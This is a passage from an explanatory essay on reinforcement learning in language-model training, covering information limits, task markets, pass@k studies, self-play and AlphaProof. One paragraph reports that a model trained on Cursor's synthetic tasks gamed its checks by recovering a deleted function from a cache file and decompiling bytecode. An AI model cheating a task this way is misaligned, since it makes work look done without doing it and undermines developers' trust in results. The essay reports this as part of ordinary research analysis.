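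Ten thousand tokens of ordinary text, at 3 bits each, provide 30,000 bits.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts that provide as many bits as 10,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30,000 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 37,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 64,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 371,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 2.6 million |

Longer tasks widen the gap. Ord guesses that tasks at the limit of what OpenAI's o3 could do needed about a million tokens of output, which would mean at most one bit of information per million tokens.

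If RL used 70 percent of Composer 2.5's compute and Kimi K2.5's original training used 15 percent, RL had 4.7 times as much. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the original training would still have offered about 6,400 times as many bits as RL's pass-or-fail rewards. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which would make the gap larger. Measured by information, the claim about quantity is far from true.

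Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, which it may not reach. He adds that partial credit can raise the limit for RL, and that many of the bits in pretraining are worth very little, such as those encoding the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits RL's breadth more than its depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, which is partly why each of the earlier GPT models surprised even its makers. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL. Chetan Rane, head of product at Scale AI, which sells training data, similarly reports that skills learned through RL generalise to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz,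 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

### Are a few bits enough?

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL works well despite providing so little information because the reward is about success at the task, which is what the developer wants. Much of the signal in pretraining concerns details that matter little, such as whether a writer chose "large" over "big". The essay points out that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, while ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing.

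The essay's other main evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those attempts, so their tokens contain almost no new information for it. The only new information is which attempts succeeded. RL uses that too, and it also learns from the failures, which imitation discards. So the comparison doesn't show that a little relevant information is more useful than a lot of irrelevant information. The fast gains are better evidence, though the essay, which is speculative by its own description, gives no measurements of them.

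The essay accepts Ord's arithmetic and argues that RL can change a model only slightly, so it works when the base model is already close to what the developer wants. An agent could not learn English through RL. Atari agents, which had to learn everything from rewards, needed millions of hours of play to master simple games.

Developers can also get more than one bit out of an attempt. Cursor did this for Composer 2.5 with what it calls textual feedback. If the model makes hundreds of tool calls in one attempt and one of them is to a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. So Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to each token. It then trains the model, without the hint, to match the new probabilities for that turn. This provides a signal for every token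 in the turn, but the extra information comes from the hint rather than from the environment.

RL may also need less compute for a given gain than it used to. Ord had separately estimated that RL training would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. He based this on OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on a mathematics competition, where a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in RL training compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent.

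Epoch AI replied that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It cited a study in which an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same multiplication of compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1. It also thinks better tasks and environments have probably made RL more efficient since o1 and o3. This seems right, but it doesn't address the argument that a pass-or-fail mark contains at most one bit, however well an algorithm uses it.

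### Who makes the tasks?

Kourabi and Patel observe that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers must build most RL tasks from scratch. A market for these tasks has developed. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for Epoch AI, and report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a product like Slack about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

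People do much of this work. Software engineers build the environment, while accountants, doctors or lawyers design the tasks, write model solutions and decide what counts as success. Where no automatic test exists, they write a rubric, a list of points that a grader checks an answer against. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in early 2026. *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) estimates that at least hundreds of experts contribute to each skill, and that the industry employing them has billions of dollars in annual revenue.

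The compute used to train on an RL task can cost more than the task itself, even at a price of $2,000 per task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15. The compute costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it has an interest in arguing that cheap ones waste money, and $15 is closer to a retail price than to what a lab pays to run its own chips. If compute cost less, the people who build the task would account for an even larger share of the total cost.

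In the same example, the human contribution is easy to miss because a person wrote perhaps a few pages for a task that leads to 160 million tokens of attempts. Yet the human input for each task costs between 8 and 83 percent of Mechanize's figure for compute.

Across a whole company the proportion is much smaller. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. One billion dollars would be about 2.5 percent of that. The larger figure covers all of Anthropic's computing, and it is not public whether Anthropic spent the billion.

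Developers can also turn old human work into tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and looked for ones where a programmer had fixed a problem and supplied tests. It ran the tests before and after each fix to check that they detected the problem. Only 21,336 usable tasks remained, or about 5 percent. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Pretraining would have taught a model to predict this code, while RL rewards the model for writing its own code that passes the programmers' tests.

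Automation is reducing the human work per task. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one method, an agent takes a working program with a large set of tests, both written by people, and deletes a feature without breaking the rest. The new task is to rebuild that feature, and the existing tests provide the reward, so nobody has to write the task by hand.

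This also created new ways to cheat. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of an outside library. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both, but somebody still had to find out what had gone wrong. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in an environment and took many rounds of checking to achieve. They also found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to recruit them. One worry was that contractors hired for their own knowledge would use a language model to do the work.

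So far, human input has mostly moved to other parts of training. Scale AI told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of the new work is deciding what a model should practise and what counts as doing it well, which is far from having agents find their own problems. Cursor's deleted features suggest how human work could eventually decrease, at least in fields where people have already written good tests.

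### Why developers are enlarging both stages

Cursor also tested whether more pretraining makes RL work better. It continued pretraining a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on code for three different lengths of time, then trained each version on the same small set of demonstrations and with the same RL process. The versions with lower prediction error on Cursor's own code earned higher rewards after RL. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes this as better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent".

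"Reliably" is a strong word for a result from three versions of one model, all tested on code. The RL runs also had a fixed length, so a weaker version might have caught up with more training. But the result is unsurprising, because a better base model leaves fewer problems on which every attempt fails. If pretraining raises the success rate on a problem from 2 to 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 15 to 57 percent. The information in each pass-or-fail mark more than triples, from 0.14 to 0.47 bits.

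The agent transcripts in mid-training also raise the success rate enough for RL to begin. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves about 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers save successful attempts from the RL environments and add them to the transcripts used in the mid-training of later models.

Cursor's later choices fit its finding. It spent most of the compute for two models after pretraining, then joined SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, with 10 times the total compute. Grok 4.7, which the two companies also trained together, has a larger base model and a longer RL run than Grok 4.6, with more problems that take many hours to complete. If developers keep enlarging both stages, RL could use far more compute each year without its share rising much. Its share would rise more if useful text ran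 out, because pretraining would stop growing while developers could keep adding compute to RL for as long as they could find new tasks.

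## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out old ones?

RL does both, but the evidence that it brings out old abilities is stronger. OpenAI's early reasoning models improved a great deal with a modest amount of RL. RL may have taught them new skills, or they may have needed only a little more training to reliably use skills they had learned in pretraining. On ordinary mathematics and coding problems, experiments with smaller models mostly suggest that the skills came from pretraining. But RL has also added abilities when a task was slightly too hard for the base model and built from skills the model already had.

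In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define elicitation as training that makes behaviour already within a model's reach more likely, and creation as training that brings new behaviour within reach. Either can produce a higher test score. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, including proofs that nobody has found yet, so Li and Liu count behaviour as within reach only if the model can produce it with a realistic amount of computing.

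### How more attempts can reverse a ranking

Researchers usually test for new abilities with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test with probability 0.02. After RL, it solves 60 percent of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

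| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 32 | 48% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 128 | 92% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the RL model at 46 attempts. RL has made this model far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but it has added no ability, since the base model could already solve all of these problems occasionally. It has also taken some ability away. This can happen because RL makes the approaches that earned rewards more likely and other approaches less likely, and some problems may need one of those other approaches.

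### The crossing in real models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually moved ahead. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

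Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and followed its scores on 821 others:

| RL updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the RL version solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

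The base model could have guessed some of its correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved. For five of the six they could judge, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a set of unit tests.

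The same test can detect new abilities. In distillation, developers train a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, and the small model can learn approaches it did not have before. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts the two were given.

Their data support the claim that RL added little better than the claim that it took abilities away. Models trained with six different RL algorithms solved between 67.0 and 69.7 percent of the 821 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 69.1 percent for the base model. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. The clearest losses relative to the base model came with longer training.

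Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RL methods, though their paper, a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, is sometimes read as applying to RL in general. They suspect that models explore little beyond the kinds of responses the base model already tends to produce, because most other responses are nonsense and get no reward. They propose letting models act in an environment over many turns as one remedy, and cite Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" as a description of this approach.

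### Longer training and longer tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argue that RL can create abilities if it runs for long enough. They report that prolonged training found strategies that base models could not reach "even under extensive sampling". But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of updates, and that performance stalled or even started to fall. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, scales up the number of rollouts instead.

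The results for agents are more favourable to RL. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of times an agent could interact with its environment in each attempt. In tool use, the RL agent's lead over the base model grew as the number of attempts rose, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that RL-trained agents also stayed ahead with several algorithms and base models, on tasks including a navigation game and multi-turn coding.

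Part of the difference arises because success rates multiply across steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,024 attempts (0.5¹⁰), so its pass@256 is only 22 percent. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, it completes the task 35 percent of the time, and eight attempts are enough for a pass rate of 97 percent. RL has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now complete the task in a practical number of attempts. By Li and Liu's definition, that can count as creation. The base model would catch up given many thousands of attempts, but few developers would pay for that many on a long task.

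### An experiment that controls what the model has read

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model learned from its corpus, which makes it hard to show that RL added something. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. (This Yue is Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University, not Yang Yue, who led the pass@k study.) Each model had 100 million weights and trained on 10 billion tokens of program-generated arithmetic word problems.

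The program began each problem with a graph showing which quantities depended on which others. It then put the graph into words using a template, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations determined the difficulty. The program supplied every intermediate value, so Zhang and colleagues could require every step to be right before counting an attempt as correct, which excluded lucky guesses.

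Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then ran RL separately on four ranges of difficulty (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 and 17–20 operations) and tested the results at three levels:

- **2–10 operations:** RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it had trained on. The base model could already solve almost all of these problems within 128 attempts.
- **11–14 operations:** The base model solved some of these within 128 attempts. RL on this range raised pass@128.
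- **15–20 operations:** The base model solved almost none of these. RL on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 here too, even though the model had never trained on problems this long.

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems are at the edge of the model's competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

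They think this reconciles the earlier studies, because pretraining corpora cover standard mathematics and code so heavily that RL has little left to add. That explanation is incomplete, because the base model in Yue and colleagues' experiment failed on 31 percent of the test problems even with 256 attempts, which left plenty of room for improvement. Perhaps those problems needed skills that the model lacked, or too few of the training problems were at the edge of its competence.

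Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a model must already know about a subject. They pretrained models on problems of every length from one setting and varied the share of problems from a second setting. The problems from the second setting were the simplest kind, with only two operations. RL then used equal numbers of problems from both settings, with up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1 percent, RL succeeded, even on the longest problems.

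Even one percent of 10 billion tokens would be 100 million tokens. The threshold is relevant to filtering, which is meant to keep a subject out of the corpus altogether, but we can't infer the threshold for a large model and a real subject from a small model trained on arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also tested dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training (next-token training on problems with 11–14 operations) and RL on the same range. Using both beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems. Among the mixes, a larger share of RL worked best on the hardest problems, while a smaller share gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations.

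### When success is very rare

In theory, RL can make even an extremely rare behaviour common. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu show that the ideal result of such training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a correct response has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every other response earns 0. The correct response's probability rises to about 2 percent if β is 0.1, and to 99.8 percent if β is 0.05.

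But training can reinforce a response only if the model produces it. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group of eight attempts in 125,000 would include a success, and the model would learn nothing from the rest. RL researchers call this the exploration problem.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured its effect by training four models to produce one exact film quotation, with a reward only for a full match:

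| Model | Success rate before RL | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing from RL because it never produced the quotation. Clay and colleagues then trained the models on examples of the quotation before applying RL. This training raised their starting rates to between 8 and 43 percent, and RL then raised all four above 92 percent.

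Clay and colleagues then tried giving partial credit on one AIME problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it about 4 percent of the time before RL and 10 percent after RL that rewarded only the right answer. When a second model also gave credit for reaching any of five steps in a known solution, the success rate rose to 92 percent. They conclude that a detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never produced before.

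Their result doesn't quite show that, because a model that succeeds 4 percent of the time has a pass@128 of about 99 percent, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it already had the ability. The version that Clay and colleagues had deliberately trained away from the correct answer is a stricter test, because it started at 0 percent. With partial credit it learned to complete more of the steps but never reached the answer. Partial credit also requires someone to know which steps lead to the solution, and nobody knows that for an unsolved problem.

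*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that the number of attempts RL needs depends on how often the base model already succeeds. In its simplified setting, each question has one correct answer, and the model earns a reward only if every token is right. If the base model produces that answer with probability α, the number of attempts grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model is no better than random guessing, the number grows exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, a ten-token answer with ten options for each token has ten billion possible answers to search.

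A reward after each token makes the search far easier. The model can try options for the first token until one is right, then move on to the second, and so on. It needs at most 10 × 10 = 100 checks.

The "base model barrier" applies to a model's average performance over many questions. To bring the error rate down to 5 percent, RL has to get the model to answer nearly all the questions correctly, including many that the base model is unlikely to answer correctly. The number of answers that must be checked depends on the base model's chance of success at the 5 percent cutoff, where only 5 percent of the questions are harder for it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that pretraining on more examples lowers the base model's error rate, but that pushing it much lower with rewards for final answers alone can take an exponential number of checks. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this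 in the worst case.

The theorem covers a much simpler model than today's language models, with training that adjusts only the final layer. Real problems often have many correct solutions, and practice on easier problems can improve a real model's chances on harder ones. So the theorem doesn't set a fixed limit for language models, but it explains why RL struggles with tasks the base model almost never completes.

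A few worked solutions can be enough to get training started. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified mathematics problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts and others that it solved only after more than 32. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to ten problems of each kind, then ran RL, and went through the whole cycle three times. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while this method raised it by 9.8. RL made the new approaches reliable, but they came from the teacher rather than the model's own experience.

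### Missing skills and missing combinations

A model can also fail because it cannot combine the skills it has. Studies disagree about whether RL can fix this on its own. Yuan and colleagues taught models to apply two functions, f and g, separately, and RL then taught them to compute f(g(x)). In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, their models could solve puzzles with more numbers and with structures they had not seen in training.

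Other studies found much less evidence of new abilities. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69 percent, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem needed both. They scored near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL taught models to solve chains of three to five subproblems only if earlier demonstrations had included chains of two. Without those demonstrations, RL brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each subproblem on its own.

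Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things before RL begins: how often the model produces a complete solution, and how well it performs each component skill when told exactly what to do. If it does well on both, RL should make its successes more frequent. If it has the skills but never produces a complete solution, it needs help combining them. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs more supervised training first.

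Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem used a sequence of two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Training before RL | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
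|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

This model knew both operations perfectly, but it needed some combined examples before RL could help. RL then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. A second Qwen model showed the same pattern, but Google's Gemma-3-1B learned to combine F and G without any combined examples. It could do so because, according to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL, which gave RL some successes to reinforce. A similar difference in rare early successes might explain why other studies of combined skills disagree.

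The part of Qu's proposal about missing skills has weaker support. Models that had seen the skill G only inside combined examples scored close to zero on G alone. Yet after they had seen 300 such examples, RL raised their pass@1 on combined problems to between 17 and 40 percent. Qu accepts that measures of component skills have not yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't.

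*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improved the individual skills. Practising the skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks, so the practical advice for developers is to train on those.

### Recalling a fact and learning one

Facts differ from skills because a model usually cannot work out a fact it has not learned. With enough practice at arithmetic, it can calculate a sum it has never seen, but it cannot reason its way to the birthplace of a little-known person.

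Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether RL improves a model's memory for facts. They asked three models short factual questions, without letting them reason first or look anything up, and rewarded correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the Natural Questions set rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent. Across three question sets and all three models, accuracy rose by an average of about 27 percent of its starting value.

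RL had made the models better at retrieving these facts, which they had already stored. Training had never rewarded the models for the answers, because Yang and colleagues had removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions. With 256 attempts per question, the original models could usually produce the same facts, and the gap between them and the RL versions narrowed substantially.

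RL helped more with facts that a model could already recall some of the time. Among questions that a model initially got wrong, RL fixed about 52 percent of those it had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts before RL, but only 6 to 13 percent of those it had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions, the models scored about 4 to 5 percent both before and after RL.

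The most useful training questions were ones that the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83 percent of the full gain. The model produced some of the correct answers later, during the many attempts of the RL run, and the rewards made those answers more likely. Claims that a model lacks an ability therefore call for caution. A model that gives the correct answer only 0.5 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of missing it in all 128 attempts.

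RL could teach a new fact by trial and error, but very inefficiently. A model choosing at random among 10,000 towns would need about 10,000 guesses on average before a reward confirmed one person's birthplace. A single sentence of text provides the same fact. An agent could also read that sentence on a web page during a task, but the fact would still come from human writing.

### New mathematics

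The strongest evidence that AI can go beyond human knowledge comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

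These results were not in any corpus, so models that begin with human text can produce knowledge that people did not have. Silver and Sutton said imitation alone probably could not deliver this kind of discovery. But a new theorem doesn't have to come from a new ability. A proof can combine published techniques, and RL may have made the model better at combining them or simply more reliable over a long argument.

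Repeated attempts could also account for some discoveries. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, 30,000 attempts give it a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is practical when a computer can recognise the right answer. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A model whose guesses are much better than random could still have found it after many attempts. Repeated attempts are a less convincing explanation for the unit distance result, because people could not have read thousands of long proofs. The model would have needed a reasonable success rate or some automatic way to pick out its best attempts.

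OpenAI and Anthropic have not fully published how they trained these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the models' performance came from pretraining, RL or the computing power spent on each problem. The companies could learn more by giving the base models the same problems, tools and number of attempts. If a base model also found the counterexample, RL would have brought out an ability that was already there. If it failed where the RL version regularly succeeded, that would be good evidence that training after pretraining had created a new ability, although the demonstrations used before RL might be partly responsible.

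## Can a general agent be trained without human text?

Nobody seems to have trained a general agent without human text yet. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying any human games, but a general agent would also have to deal with language, science and everyday life. Several language models have learned from what their developers call "zero data", meaning that people supplied no questions or answers for the RL stage, but all of these models had already trained on a corpus of human text. Testing whether a system is independent of human data therefore requires checking for human input in its corpus, demonstrations, tasks, environments and graders.

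### AlphaGo Zero and the rules of Go

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating 100,000 games between top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). AlphaGo Zero skipped that step and started by playing random moves against itself.

It combined a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network estimated how promising each move was and who would probably win. The search used these estimates to look ahead through likely continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the winner of the game, so the network was still imitating a player, in this case a slightly stronger version of itself. As the network improved, the search became stronger too and produced better moves for the network to learn from.

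After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion (Google DeepMind, 2017). The result shows that a program can reach superhuman play without training on human games but, as with AlphaZero, it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving them out.

Several features of Go made this possible. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* points out that Go is a tightly constrained game with no hidden information, and that training required accurately simulating millions of games. The rules specify the result of each move, so the search could explore a line of play without getting the board position wrong. They also determine who won, so nobody had to judge the play. Self-play kept the two sides evenly matched, so the program won about half its games, the rate at which a win-or-lose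 result provides the most information.

AlphaGo Zero trained without a corpus or demonstrations. Apart from the program's design, its only human input was the rules of Go. Nobody can write a comparable set of rules for running a business or treating a patient.

### How much human work went into AlphaProof

A computer can also check every step of a mathematical proof if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, which AlphaProof uses. At each step, AlphaProof is given what remains to be proved and chooses a tactic, an instruction that moves the proof forward. It loses one point per tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

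Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof as starting from about 100,000 human proofs and generating 100 million more. The fuller account by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, lists much more human material:

- about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, which the network went through roughly 50 times in pretraining
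- about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of formal proofs that people wrote
- about 1 million problems in ordinary language, which a version of Google's Gemini model turned into 80 million formal problems
- about 3,500 problems that people had translated into Lean by hand

The Mathlib steps also made up 10 percent of the examples in each RL update, so AlphaProof trained on human proofs far more often than you would expect from their small number.

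AlphaProof needed so many problems because, as Hubert and colleagues explain, mathematics has no single starting point that leads to every other statement. A Go program can reach every legal position by playing from the empty board, but a program learning to prove theorems has to be given a wide range of statements to prove.

The translations didn't have to be accurate. Gemini's first attempt was right for 60 percent of a sample of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but even a mistranslated problem is a formal statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove and Lean can check. AlphaProof could therefore use the human problems as starting material without anyone supplying the solutions.

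AlphaProof then improved a great deal through experience. The final version solved about 30 percent of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after training for two to three days on variations of each one. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. These results are good evidence for the claim about ability, but AlphaProof is a poor example of independence because people contributed in all five places.

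### From human questions to self-made ones

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, skipped worked demonstrations and went straight from a pretrained base model to RL, as did Olmo 3's RL-Zero. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this recipe still depends on questions and answers collected by people. The similar models in its comparison trained on 2,000 to 484,000 such problems.

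Zhao and colleagues wanted to remove the questions too. In their method, one model plays two roles, proposer and solver, and the programming language Python acts as the judge:

1. The proposer looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different Python program, along with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program. If the program works, gives the same output twice and avoids a list of risky packages, the task is valid.
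3. The solver sees part of the task and has to supply the rest. It might have to predict the program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the solver's answer.
5. The training program updates the model in both roles.

The solver gets a basic reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns more for harder tasks, but nothing for tasks the solver always or never solves. Self-play began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

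*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a base model in turns, without using Python. One copy writes mathematics questions and the other answers them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The method keeps only the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, because those are neither too easy nor too unclear.

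The two methods reward different levels of difficulty. If *p* is the share of attempts that count as correct, the proposer earns 1 − *p* in Absolute Zero and 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5| in R-Zero, before penalties:

| Attempts counted as correct | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
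| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours tasks that the solver can barely solve. Doing the same in R-Zero would be risky, because low agreement among answers there often means the question makes no sense or the most common answer is wrong.

Neither method suits tasks without a single right answer, such as giving advice or writing a story. For those, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model, a separate network that scores the quality of replies. One model writes requests as the challenger and answers them as the solver. The challenger gets a higher reward when the answers score badly, and the solver gets a higher reward when they score well.

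As the solver improves, a fixed reward model eventually can't tell better answers from worse ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) therefore trains the reward model, or judge, as well. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, so *J-Zero* uses pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. In others, an answer the models assembled from smaller subtasks should beat one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

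Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 87.9 percent of the time in the first round and about 66 percent later. It preferred the assembled answer only 21.1 percent of the time in the first round, so those pairs mostly trained the judge to favor the worse answer. From the fourth round it preferred the assembled answer more than half the time, and eventually in 70 to 80 percent of cases.

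### What the models gained, and what they started with

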